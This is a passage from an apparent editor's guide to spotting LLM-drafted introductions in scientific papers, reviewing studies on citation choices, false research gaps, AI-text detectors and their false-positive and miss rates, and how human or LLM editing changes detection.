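The authors' list isn't a neutral standard either. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) had an LLM judge how relevant the cited works were to 250 computer science papers. It rated 51% of the authors' citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of the works that the best automatic search systems picked. Part of the difference comes from citations made for good reason, such as credit for a standard method or a piece of software. Authors were also 2.5 times as likely as the best search systems to pick their own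 or a co-author's work.

### Which works LLMs choose to cite

LLMs choose sources largely by fame, while human authors choose them partly by acquaintance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citing sentences from 1,746 language processing papers and had six LLMs write replacements, choosing their own citations. The sentences came from all parts of the papers, so the results aren't specific to introductions. The models' choices were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the authors' choices. The gap was widest in sentences that cited a work to support a claim. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in published papers. When a reference list contained an invented reference, even its genuine references leaned towards prominent authors.

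Evidence on the age of the cited works conflicts. The models Liu and colleagues tested chose older works than the human authors did, and the gap was 1.6 to 3.3 years when the sentence criticised a work or contrasted it with the authors' own. But *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models favoured recent work. The experiments gave different tasks to different models, and an editor shouldn't treat the age of the cited works as evidence either way.

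The models cited the authors' own work or that of their direct collaborators in at most 1.6% of cases, against 7–10% for the authors themselves. If a single introduction from an established group cites none of the group's earlier papers, that is still only weak evidence that a model drafted it. Sahu and colleagues put the share of citations to the authors themselves or a co-author at about 5% for people and 2% for the best search systems. If citations are independent, an introduction with 14 of them would have none of this kind about half the time when a person chose them and about three-quarters of the time when a search system did.

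The models were also less critical. Human authors used 19% of their citations to disagree with a work or contrast it with their own, and the models used 11–17%. When the authors' sentence was critical, the model's replacement was supportive in 13–31% of cases. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made essentially no difference, so the milder tone doesn't seem to come from a lack of information. But in an introduction with 14 citations, the average difference is at most about one critical citation, which is too small to judge a single paper by.

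How an introduction uses its citations may be more revealing. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers matched by problem. In the introduction and related work sections, it counted citations that were not compared or connected to other works. This count alone identified the AI-generated paper in 79% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Such disconnected citations may be part of why assessors called GPT-4's medical introductions superficial.

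### Does the source support the sentence?

A cited paper may exist and still have nothing to do with the claim it accompanies. Garg and colleagues provide evidence of this from a small set of human ratings. Three of the researchers rated 80 introductions, four for each of 20 papers, written by GPT-4o and by LLaMA 4 Maverick with three kinds of prompt. The introductions scored 4.4 to 5.0 out of 5 for avoiding invention, the highest of the ten criteria overall, but only 3.3 to 4.2 for how well citations fitted their context. The models were given the related papers' titles and abstracts, so they had little need to invent anything, but they often used real sources badly. Only one person rated each introduction, and the raters had designed the benchmark.

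Checking whether a source supports a claim takes much longer than looking up the source's title, because somebody has to read the source. Software is a weak substitute. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight LLM judges on this task. Their F1 scores were between 0.65 and 0.75, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. The benchmark was deliberately hard, with only 18% of claims supported, so an editor may get higher scores with ordinary papers.

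An editor with limited time can pick the two or three citations that matter most to the argument, usually those just before the gap, and read at least their abstracts. In the example introduction, these are the studies by Ito and Brandt. The introduction depends on both studies having tested students on the day they watched the film, which an editor can check in the methods sections in a minute or two.

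A mismatch between a sentence and the paper it cites is much weaker evidence of an LLM than an invented reference is, because people also cite papers they haven't read properly. *Towards AI-assisted Academic Writing* (Liebling, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with six experienced researchers, several of whom said that lack of time affected which works they cited and that they sometimes cited papers they hadn't read in full. CIDRAP, citing earlier reviews, reports that about one in four references in medical journals contains some error. If an editor finds a mismatch, the author must fix it, whoever caused it.

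### Is the gap real?

An LLM can easily write a gap statement, and a reader can't tell from the wording whether it is true. Introductions that ChatGPT wrote from only a title included gap statements far more often than human-written ones did, but researchers seem to have counted these statements without checking how many are false. The evidence that LLMs invent or overstate gaps is therefore indirect.

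Some mistaken claims of novelty come from how introduction-writing systems work. Liebling and colleagues built one that uses an LLM to identify which paragraphs of a manuscript are new compared with the works in its reference list. The system can't detect an earlier study that the author missed, so a paragraph may pass as new because the list is incomplete. The same problem arises when someone gives an LLM a folder of papers and asks for the gap. One of the system's introductions called its topic a "critical yet underexplored area of research" in a paragraph that had already strayed from the paper's subject.

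Some LLMs also appear too willing to accept that something is new. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of automated peer reviewers, found that SEA called a paper's contribution novel in 83% of its statements about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers and 41% for another system, DeepReview. *PRISM* also explains that gap claims are hard to test because a search that finds nothing similar seems to confirm that the work is new, but refuting the claim requires finding the particular earlier paper that did the same thing.

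It is better to search as if the gap were false. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes an automated research system, has its literature agent assume that the central claim is already known and look for the proof. The agent then gives the claim one of four labels. The example introduction says it is unclear whether students who watched with subtitles still know more words a month later. An editor could apply the labels to it like this:

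- **Open:** searches under several names, including "captions" and "delayed test", find no study that tested students after the first day.
- **Partial:** a study tested students after one week, so the gap is smaller than the introduction claims.
- **Known:** a study tested them after a month, with the same kind of film and learners.
- **Equivalent known:** a study answered the same question in different terms, perhaps as research on "multimedia glosses".

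A false gap on its own is weak evidence of LLM use, since human authors overlook earlier work too. It is more suspicious when the introduction cites the study that closes the gap. An author who had seen the four-week test in Brandt's article would be unlikely to write that nobody had done one, but an LLM that had seen only the title and abstract might. A person who had only skimmed the article could make the same mistake, so an editor should ask about it before drawing a conclusion.

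### Does the paper deliver what the introduction promises?

The last check needs only the paper itself. The editor lists every statement in the introduction about the study and looks for support in the methods or results. The example introduction describes 90 students and tests after one day and four weeks. The methods section should describe both tests, and the results should give figures for 90 students or explain why there are fewer.

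*Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026) describes a way to automate this, in which GPT-4o extracts the novelty claims from the introduction and compares them with the methods section. The paper also notes that public reviews of conference papers often complain of overstated novelty and half-finished contributions. Human authors have long overpromised too, so overpromising alone is poor evidence that an LLM drafted the introduction.

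LLM-drafted introductions also tend to be vague about the study. In the human ratings by Garg and colleagues, the summary of the paper's own contributions scored 3.3 to 4.2 out of 5. This was about the same as the score for the use of citations, and the two were the lowest-rated criteria. The models had only the title, the abstract and the related papers. In a closer look at one paper, they consistently left out research questions and specific contributions that this input didn't mention. An LLM that had only the abstract can therefore be expected to write an introduction that adds nothing about the study beyond it. But many human authors also repeat their abstract, and an LLM that had the full paper could do better.

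When an LLM has more of the paper to work from, its claims mostly agree with the author's. Liebling and colleagues' system used the author's manuscript and references to write introductions for 14 economics papers. An LLM extracted 52 claims from these introductions, and an LLM judged that 47 of them (90%) followed from the original introductions. Agreement with the author doesn't show that the claims are true or that the generated introductions cover everything important.

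One failure involved a paper that used a 1973 volcanic eruption in Iceland, which forced people to move, to study how the place where people live affects their economic fortunes. The generated introduction was about the impact of natural disasters on economic development. The model had mistaken the paper's most striking feature for its subject. An editor could spot this without seeing the original introduction, because the rest of the paper would be about a different question.

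Oh and colleagues looked for mismatches across whole papers. The table shows how often each measure identified the AI-generated paper in a pair.

| What the researchers counted | Share of pairs identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Sections, tables and figures that no other section refers to | 91% |
| Sentences that largely repeat earlier sections | 72% |
| Key claims in the introduction that nothing earlier leads up to | 59% |

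The best of these measures concerns the links between sections, so it reflects how the whole paper was produced more than how the introduction was written. In this test, AI systems had done the studies and written the entire papers. If an LLM drafted only the introduction, and a person did the research and wrote the rest, most of the figures and tables would have their usual cross-references. The measure that uses only the introduction was barely better than guessing.

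The comparison also favoured the human-written papers, because leading venues had accepted all of them. Among conference submissions, those that reviewers rated lower scored worse on the combined measure, so a disjointed paper may be weak rather than machine-written. A table that the text never discusses is worth raising with the author either way.

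## Running a detector

A detector is the quickest check, because it needs only the text of an introduction and returns a score in seconds. Some venues already run one on every submission. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran the commercial detector Pangram on its position paper track and rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*). How far to trust a detector's score depends partly on how the detector produces it.

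### Counting features of style

The easiest kind of detector to understand counts features that a person has chosen. Desaire, Chua and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing academic science writing from humans or ChatGPT with over 99% accuracy*, built one from 64 commentaries by scientists in the journal *Science* and 128 texts by ChatGPT on the same subjects. They compared the two sets by eye and chose 20 features that differed, which fall into four groups.

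| Group | More common in the scientists' texts | More common in ChatGPT's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | Many sentences and words | Few sentences and words |
| Sentence length | A mixture, with more sentences over 35 words and under 10 | Similar lengths throughout |
| Punctuation | Question marks, dashes, brackets, semicolons, colons | Single quotation marks |
| Words and characters | "However", "but", "although", "because", numbers, capital letters | "Others", "researchers" |

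The program turns each paragraph into a list of 20 numbers. XGBoost, a standard learning method, then builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few tests, such as whether the paragraph has more than a certain number of words, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The trees' combined score labels the paragraph as human or ChatGPT. The document gets the label that most of its paragraphs got, and the first paragraph's label breaks a tie.

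An editor can look at the 20 numbers and see why the program classified a text as it did, which is rare among detectors. But the features describe GPT-3.5, the LLM that the builders used for comparison. In this sample, the scientists used more dashes than the LLM did, though many readers now take dashes as a sign of an LLM.

### Training a neural network

Other builders leave the choice of features to a neural network. They take a network already trained on a lot of ordinary text, give it thousands of texts labelled "human" or "LLM", and adjust its weights until its outputs match the labels.

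Nakajima and Mizuno used RoBERTa, a fairly small network with 125 million parameters. They took abstracts published from 2009 to 2018 in *PNAS*, a general science journal, and had LLMs write a new version of each. They trained the network on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest, keeping both versions of a paper in the same set so that the network couldn't benefit from having seen the topic before.

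The network returns a score, and the builders must decide which scores to flag. Nakajima and Mizuno scored 5,000 human-written abstracts that the network had not seen and set the threshold so that 1% of them would be flagged. They report every detection rate for their own detectors at this false positive rate.

A network can pick up differences that nobody thought to list, including useless ones. In Nakajima and Mizuno's data, the LLMs wrote curved quotation marks, while the published abstracts they received had straight ones. Nakajima and Mizuno converted both to the same plain characters before training, because a network might otherwise learn to recognise only the quotation marks.

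### Measuring how predictable the text is

Some detectors need no labelled examples. Because LLMs mostly choose likely words, their text tends to be more predictable to a language model than human text is. The usual measure is perplexity, which Gralha and Pimentel (2024), in *Gotcha GPT*, define as the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities, where a token is a word or part of a word. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, this is the same as:

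perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose a language model assigns the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, each based on the words before it. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. If the author had ended the phrase with an unusual word, with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.25, the perplexity would have been 6.32. A perplexity-based detector treats a low value as a sign that an LLM drafted the text.

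Many such detectors also measure burstiness, a word with two meanings. Gralha and Pimentel use it for the tendency of particular words to cluster, and others use it for variation in sentence length. Gralha and Pimentel's program feeds perplexity, burstiness and sentence statistics into a trained classifier. It misclassified five of 420 short passages from chemistry papers, including introductions, but all the LLM passages came from ChatGPT 3.5.

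Perplexity has a weakness in introductions, because the stock openings that authors learn from textbooks would score low whoever wrote them. An unusual subject also raises perplexity regardless of the author. Newer methods try to correct for this. One of them, Binoculars, compares the predictions of two language models, so that a topic unfamiliar to both doesn't by itself make a text look human.

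In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. Four detectors that rely on simple token statistics flagged at least 99.8% of these human-written texts as machine-written. Six methods that refine these statistics flagged far fewer, from 0% (Binoculars) to 25% (Fast-DetectGPT). Three trained classifiers flagged 17%, 88% and 93%.

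A detector that flags everything has the wrong threshold for academic writing, however well it works elsewhere. A false positive rate of zero isn't enough to recommend a detector either, since it may also miss text written by LLMs. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two of the trained classifiers on their abstracts, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human text. All four missed more than two-thirds of the abstracts from every LLM. An editor who runs a free research detector with its default settings will probably learn nothing from the result.

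Watermarking would avoid most of these problems. The developer of an LLM makes it favour certain words according to a secret pattern, and anyone with the right tool can later test a text for that pattern. A reader of a paper can seldom run this test, because it works only if the author used a model whose developer added a watermark and released the tool. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), OpenAI has not released such a tool, citing concern about stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers.

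### A detector for chemistry introductions

Desaire, Chua and colleagues (2023), in *Accurately detecting AI text*, applied the style-counting method to introductions. They took 100 introductions, ten from each of ten American Chemical Society journals, and had GPT-3.5 write two versions of each, one from the title and one from the abstract. They tested the program on introductions from other issues of the same journals. It recognised all the introductions GPT-3.5 had drafted from titles and 98% of those drafted from abstracts.

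Its false positive rate is less clear. ChemistryViews reports that the program classified 94% of the human-written text correctly, while Chemistry World reports 100%. One figure may come from the training texts and the other from the new issues. At 94%, an editor who ran the program on 50 human-written submissions would wrongly flag about three.

The researchers ran two general detectors on the same material. Scientific American reports that ZeroGPT, a free website, caught between 35% and 65% of the LLM-drafted introductions, depending on the version of ChatGPT and whether it had worked from a title or an abstract. OpenAI's own classifier caught between 10% and 55%. OpenAI withdrew that tool within six months of launch. *Reimagining pharmacology education* repeats the company's figures, according to which the tool caught 26% of LLM text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text.

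The comparison favored the chemistry program, which had been trained on the same journals, the same LLM and the same two kinds of prompt used in the test, while the general tools had to handle any text. The researchers then ran a harder test with 150 introductions from three chemistry journals outside the training set, the newer GPT-4, and prompts that told ChatGPT to write like a chemist or to fool an AI detector. The program was still right 92–98% of the time.

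It failed on newspapers. When the researchers gave it articles from university newspapers, all written by people, it misjudged most of them.

This happens because the program has learned only how chemists' introductions differ from ChatGPT's imitations of them. Chemists write long paragraphs full of numbers, brackets and capital letters. Newspaper reporters write short paragraphs with few of these, so the program probably classifies their articles as ChatGPT's based on these features. The earlier test on *Science* commentaries hinted at this problem. In cross-validation the program misjudged one document of 192, which was about a scientist who had recently died rather than a research advance.

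The same narrowness explains the high accuracy. A general detector has to allow for novelists, bloggers and students, and with writers that varied, three semicolons in a 200-word paragraph don't help identify its source. When every human author is a chemist writing an introduction, small differences become informative. Desaire and colleagues also don't expect any feature to work alone. They use 20, and only one is sentence-length variation, which hardly changed in the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues studied.

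Desaire and colleagues describe their contribution as "a method, not a universal model", which seems right. A journal in another field would have to collect its own introductions, have current LLMs write counterparts and train again. Debby Cotton, an education researcher quoted in Chemistry World, warns that detectors often look very accurate in early tests but are rarely as accurate in wider use.

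### Current detectors on scientific text

Most editors will use a commercial detector, and these have improved greatly since 2023. Four tests from 2026 used text from recent LLMs and human text written before ChatGPT.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash write new abstracts from the full text of papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used research abstracts mixed with encyclopedia pages, Reddit posts and news. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on passages by 99 authors, a third of them scientists. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the main figures. Nakajima and Mizuno sent Pangram their *PNAS* abstracts and versions by 23 LLMs, each of which had reduced an abstract to a list of key points and then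 turned the list back into prose.

| Test | Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged | LLM texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | Pangram 0, GPTZero 0 | Pangram 2.6%, GPTZero 15.7% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts of four kinds | Pangram 0, GPTZero 0 | None |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | Pangram 0, GPTZero 0, Originality.ai 19 | At most 0.7% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | Pangram 1 | Pangram 6.5–79.8%, depending on the LLM |

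The false positive rates are very low. Finding no errors in 306 abstracts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. One error in 5,000 puts the true rate at about 0.1% at most, at least for edited abstracts in one prestigious journal. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, found the same contrast in everyday prose such as reviews and news, where Pangram made almost no errors while open-source detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for AI writing.

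The share of LLM texts that a detector misses is much less certain. In the test by Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram missed 26 of 400 abstracts by GPT-5 but 319 of 400 by Muse-Glimmer, an open model Meta released in 2026. Across all 23 LLMs, it missed about a third. It missed more in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%).

These results may differ from the nearly perfect scores in the other tests because the LLMs and the task were different. Karr and colleagues' model wrote from a whole article, while Nakajima and Mizuno's models wrote from key points of a human abstract, which may have kept some of the author's phrasing. An introduction that an LLM drafts from an author's notes is closer to Nakajima and Mizuno's harder test.

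Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on 336 unaltered published abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 15% of them, with rates from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues think the difference between fields suggests that the detectors treat scholarly domains unevenly. That may be part of the explanation, but neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Theologians' prose style would have had to change a great deal in ten years to explain the flags, so LLM use seems a likelier cause.

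None of these four tests used introductions. Cheng and colleagues did test introductions, but with three free detectors and an older LLM, GPT-4o. The detectors estimated the percentage of each text that an LLM had written.

| Detector | Mean score, human-written introductions | Mean score, drafted from the title | Mean score, drafted from bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGPT | 6.5 | 92.5 | 89.9 |
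| Phrasly | 5.9 | 92.4 | 85.6 |
| Grammarly | 1.6 | 50.0 | 62.5 |

ZeroGPT and Phrasly separated human-written introductions from LLM drafts well, but they hardly distinguished drafts written from a title from drafts written from a person's points. An editor therefore can't tell from a high score who supplied the ideas. Individual scores were less stable than the averages, and the two detectors' scores for the same text could differ by about 22 points in either direction. Cheng and colleagues used the published introductions verbatim, presumably with their citations, which may have made the human texts easier to recognise.

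They had also planned to include GPTZero but dropped it after a pilot on five papers because it often misclassified human introductions as LLM text. A year later, GPTZero flagged no human text in the three larger tests that included it. The detector had probably changed, although the free website and the paid version may also behave differently. Old test results are therefore a poor guide to how well the version an editor would use now works.

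### What a new LLM does to a detector

To measure how quickly a detector goes out of date, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own networks on some LLMs and tested them on others. When a network was trained on the same LLM it had to judge, it caught a median of 99.9% of that LLM's abstracts across the 23 LLMs. Networks trained only on earlier models from the same company caught more than 85% of the abstracts from each of 18 of the 20 new models, but only 27% of GPT-5's and 4% of Muse-Glimmer's.

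These failures matched changes in vocabulary. Age alone doesn't explain them, since several other new generations caused no trouble. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the two models whose word frequencies differed most from those of their closest predecessor. Across all pairs of models, the more two models' vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one was at catching the other. Updating a detector can also make it miss older LLMs that authors may still be using. Networks trained on the three newest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of the abstracts by GPT-4.

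To cover every LLM, an institution could run all 23 networks and flag any abstract that at least one of them flags. This caught nearly all LLM-written abstracts, including 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's, but it also flagged 12% of the human-written ones. Each network wrongly flagged only a few human abstracts, but different networks flagged different ones, so the errors added up. A single network trained on all 23 LLMs flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's.

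Pangram seems to make a similar trade-off to the single network, with even fewer false alarms and more misses. A detector's score means little without the version number and the date. Pangram's makers retired the tested version on September 30, 2026, soon after the researchers finished, so its miss rate for Muse-Glimmer may already be different.

### Asking a chatbot

Some readers paste a suspicious passage into ChatGPT and ask whether ChatGPT wrote it. Sebo (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Recognize Its Own Writing in Scientific Abstracts?*, tested this with 100 abstracts published in 2000 in general medical journals. ChatGPT-4.0 wrote a new abstract for each paper from the full text. Sebo then had it rate each of the 200 abstracts from 0 (definitely the authors) to 10 (definitely ChatGPT), and repeated the ratings.

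ChatGPT misjudged 49% of the abstracts in the first round and 47.5% in the second, where guessing would give 50%. In the first round it attributed to itself 49 of its own abstracts and 47 of the human ones. It changed its answer on 67 of the 200 abstracts between rounds, although the texts were identical. It never gave a 5, the score for "unsure", so readers would have had no warning that its answers were close to guesses.

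A chatbot does not normally have access to what it wrote in other people's conversations, so it can only judge the style. Nobody has trained it for that or set a threshold for calling a text machine-written. An earlier experiment that Sebo cites found up to 83% accuracy with ChatGPT-3.5, but on short general essays from simple prompts.

Sebo tried one model with one prompt, and a newer model might do better. But in the one comparable test from 2026, Karr and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, as a judge alongside the commercial detectors. It wrongly flagged 47% of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 as AI-written.

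### Length, threshold and citations

An editor who runs a detector should give it the whole introduction. In the test on *Science* commentaries, the program of Desaire and colleagues classified 94% of single paragraphs correctly and 99.5% of whole documents. The second figure is close to the 99.8% expected from a majority vote over five paragraphs, if each verdict is right 94% of the time and the errors are independent.

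Perplexity also becomes more stable as a text gets longer. The one unusual word in the four-token example raised the perplexity from 2.83 to 6.32, but in a passage of 100 similar tokens, the same word would raise the perplexity only to 2.92.

Checking the paragraphs one by one and reacting to any flag has the opposite effect. With the same 6% error rate, a five-paragraph introduction written by a human would have a 27% chance of containing at least one flagged paragraph. Gralha and Pimentel advise professors to run as many detectors as possible before making an accusation. This is sound if the professor acts only when the detectors agree, but if one flag is enough, every extra detector makes a false accusation more likely.

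Choosing a threshold often means choosing which labels to count. Pangram and GPTZero both sort texts into human, AI and mixed, and GPTZero adds a level of confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of university applications, found that both detectors had very low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT when the researchers counted only the "AI" label. When they also counted "mixed" essays and accepted low confidence, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. An editor who wants to avoid false accusations should count only a confident "AI" label.

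Moving the numerical cut-off makes much less difference. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent published abstracts it flagged fell from 15.8% to 14.9%, which suggests that few texts score in the middle.

A journal can measure the false positive rate for its own field by running the detector on introductions it published before November 2022. If the detector flags none of 100, the true rate is probably below 3%, and if it flags none of 300, the rate is probably below about 1%. This takes an afternoon and, unlike a test on *PNAS* abstracts, covers the journal's own conventions. It doesn't measure the rate for manuscripts by authors with weaker English, because editors and copy editors have usually worked on the published versions.

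It is best to remove citations before running a detector. The program of Desaire and colleagues counts brackets, numbers and capital letters as signs of human writing, and a citation such as "(Okafor, 2020)" contains all three. An LLM's draft with many citations, real or invented, could look more human for that reason alone. For their later classifier, Desaire and colleagues used a short script that deleted every pair of square brackets with no space inside. This works for numbered citations, but citations by name and year need more care because round brackets also contain ordinary remarks.

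None of these studies tested whether removing citations changes a commercial detector's score. Removing them is still safer, because the best evidence on those detectors comes from abstracts, which seldom contain citations. It is also better to use text from a Word file where possible. Copying from a PDF adds line breaks and stray characters, and Gralha and Pimentel's program detected 80% of disguised LLM texts from PDFs, compared with 90% from Word files.

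A submitted manuscript is confidential, and Gralha and Pimentel point out that pasting it into a website may breach the author's rights. Their program runs without uploading anything. A reviewer who wants to use a commercial detector should leave that to the editor, who can check whether the journal has an agreement with the company.

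## When the text has been edited

Detectors work best on unedited LLM text. Their results differ when an LLM has edited a human's text, when a person has revised an LLM's draft, and when an author, often one writing in a second language, has paid a professional to edit the English.

### A human text edited by an LLM

Desaire and colleagues tested their 2024 classifier on introductions that ChatGPT had changed to different degrees. The classifier works like their chemistry detector but learned from harder material. They collected 1,000 introductions written in 2022, 100 from each of ten journals published by MDPI, in fields from vaccines to energy. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each one in about four paragraphs, with an instruction not to plagiarize, so the classifier could rely only on differences in style.

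The program measures 23 features of each paragraph and estimates how likely it is that a human wrote it. It attributes the introduction to a human if the average of these estimates is above 0.5. In cross-validation it correctly classified 99% of the human introductions and 91% of ChatGPT's. On new introductions its false positive rate was about 1%, but the rate varied by journal. It flagged two of 500 introductions in *Sensors* and 12 of 500 in *Cancers*, and the spread across the ten journals is wider than chance would usually produce.

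The researchers then gave it introductions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written or edited in response to new prompts. Karr and colleagues made a similar comparison with commercial detectors on their 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The table gives the share of texts each detector flagged.

| What the LLM did | Classifier of Desaire and colleagues, introductions | Pangram, abstracts | GPTZero, abstracts |
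|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrected the grammar | About 30% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Improved the existing text | About two-thirds | 64% | 38% |
| Wrote a new text | Over 85% | 97% | 84% |

All three detectors flagged fewer texts when the LLM did less. The third row, which Karr and colleagues call light refinement, covers quite heavy editing. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. A request to fix only the grammar would presumably have produced fewer flags.

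Desaire and colleagues don't regard the 30% detection rate as a weakness, because they had no interest in detecting grammar correction, which they think poses no risk to a paper's quality. An editor whose journal requires authors to disclose every use of an LLM would disagree, because the detector would miss seven in ten undisclosed corrections.

An author's request is also a poor guide to how much an LLM will change the text. In *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals*, Chemaya and Martin (2024) had GPT-3.5 correct the grammar of 2,716 abstracts from *Management Science* and, separately, rewrite them in academic language. They scored both versions with the commercial detector Originality.ai. At least a quarter of the abstracts in each group scored close to the maximum, and for 24% of the papers the grammar-corrected version scored higher than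 the rewritten one. Models newer than GPT-3.5 may keep closer to the request.

### Why mixing weakens the signal

A simple model shows why detection has to get worse as human and LLM wording mix. Suppose that each word gives a detector a little evidence. The evidence averages zero if a human chose the word and some fixed positive amount if an LLM did, with a lot of random variation in both cases. The score of a text is the average over its words. If an LLM chose only a share *p* of them, the average evidence shrinks to *p* times its full value, but the random variation stays about the same. The distance between the text and typical human writing, measured in standard deviations of the score, is then:

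distance = *p* × *D*

where *D* is the distance for a text that is entirely the LLM's. Let *D* be 4, and let the detector flag any text more than 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, which is 1% of human texts if the scores follow a normal distribution. It will catch 95% of the texts that are wholly the LLM's, 37% of those in which the LLM chose half the words, and 13% of those in which it chose 30%.

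A longer text helps, but the distance grows only with the square root of the length. A text half written by an LLM would have to be four times as long as one written entirely by an LLM to be as easy to recognise, and introductions are seldom that long.

The model assumes that the words an LLM puts into a human text look like the words of a text it drafted itself. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* that this is only partly true. They compared human texts with LLM-generated texts and with 273,420 versions that three LLMs made by editing 1,000 human texts with 31 prompts. The texts were encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, Reddit posts, stories and abstracts from the preprint server arXiv.

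Shan and colleagues measured 14 simple features of style. The two that best separated generated text from human text were lexical diversity and entropy, which is high when a text spreads its words evenly over its vocabulary. Generated texts scored higher on both. Editing raised diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. The clearest change was in lexical density, the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, which had done little to distinguish generated text from human text. A classifier using these features could separate edited text from generated text but was much worse at separating edited text from human text. A detector trained only on LLM-drafted introductions may therefore rely on the wrong features when it is given an edited one.

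Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, measured the decline directly on the same texts edited to different degrees. They took 936 human drafts from the collection that Shan and colleagues had built, each with three LLM-edited versions. They measured the amount of editing with the edit ratio, which is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. An edit ratio of 0.7 means most of the wording is new.

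One detector needs no training examples. It uses a language model to estimate the probability of each word twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the word before. The extra context usually makes the actual word easier to predict. This gain, relative to the gain expected from the model's probabilities, tends to be larger in LLM text than in human text.

Tang and colleagues counted 936 human-drafted texts as human however much an LLM had edited them. They set the detector's threshold to flag 5% of these texts, then checked how many of 936 LLM-generated texts it caught. It caught 79% when the human drafts were unedited and 52% when LLMs had changed 60–80% of the wording. Counting heavily edited drafts as human lowers the catch rate because editing raises their scores. The threshold then has to rise to keep the share flagged at 5%, and more of the LLM-generated texts, which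 were the same each time, fall below it.

Seven older methods did even worse. After the heaviest editing, they scored the edited human drafts higher than the LLM-generated texts more often than the reverse. Five of the seven had also done this on unedited texts from the same collection, so editing is not the only reason.

### Finding the edited words

A single score for a whole introduction doesn't show which parts an LLM edited. In *MIXDETECT*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a detector that scores each word. For training, they aligned human texts with their LLM-edited versions and marked every word of the edited version as kept, substituted or inserted. A substituted word counts as a small change if it means nearly the same in context as the word it replaced. An inserted word counts as the largest possible change. The trained detector takes only the edited text as input.

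For each word, MixDetect estimates the probability that an LLM changed it and, if so, how large the change was. Averaged over a text, these give the scope of the editing (the share of words affected) and its intensity (the average size of the changes), and the two multiply to an overall score:

overall score = scope × intensity

Suppose an LLM edits 40% of the words in an introduction but changes each only slightly, with an intensity of 0.25. The overall score is 0.1. The score is the same if the LLM writes one new paragraph that makes up 10% of the introduction and leaves the rest alone, because the scope is 0.1 and the intensity is 1. An editor would probably care much more about the new paragraph, particularly if it contains the gap statement.

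MixDetect would score a random edited word from the test texts above a random unedited one 88.5% of the time. This is a good result, but it pools words from all the texts, so it partly reflects how well MixDetect tells heavily edited texts from untouched ones. Picking out the edited words within a single text is probably harder. The editor would also see false alarms, since even a small error rate per word adds up over 600 words. And the method can't mark a sentence that the LLM deleted, because nothing remains to score.

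When Bao, Ren and colleagues tested MixDetect on texts that LLMs had polished to increasing degrees, its overall score rose from 0.085 to 0.317. Most of the increase came from scope, because LLMs asked for more polishing changed more words but didn't change each word much more. This fits the model above, in which the share of the LLM's words determines the strength of the signal. The researchers did not test introductions separately.

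### An LLM draft edited by a person

People who revise an LLM's draft seem to replace rather little of its wording. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write abstracts for 45 computer science papers published in 2024. They paid 300 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, to prepare three abstracts each for an imaginary conference. Some worked on GPT-4o's abstracts and others on the published ones, and about half of each group knew where the text had come from. The editing window blocked copying, to stop participants from passing the work to another LLM. Each participant could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted the result.

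When the researchers ran the edited GPT-4o abstracts through Pangram, it still classed roughly four in five as AI-generated. It missed 18% when the participants hadn't known the source and 23% when they had, a difference that could easily be chance with about 225 abstracts in each group. Pangram may also have missed a few of the abstracts before editing, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of editing.

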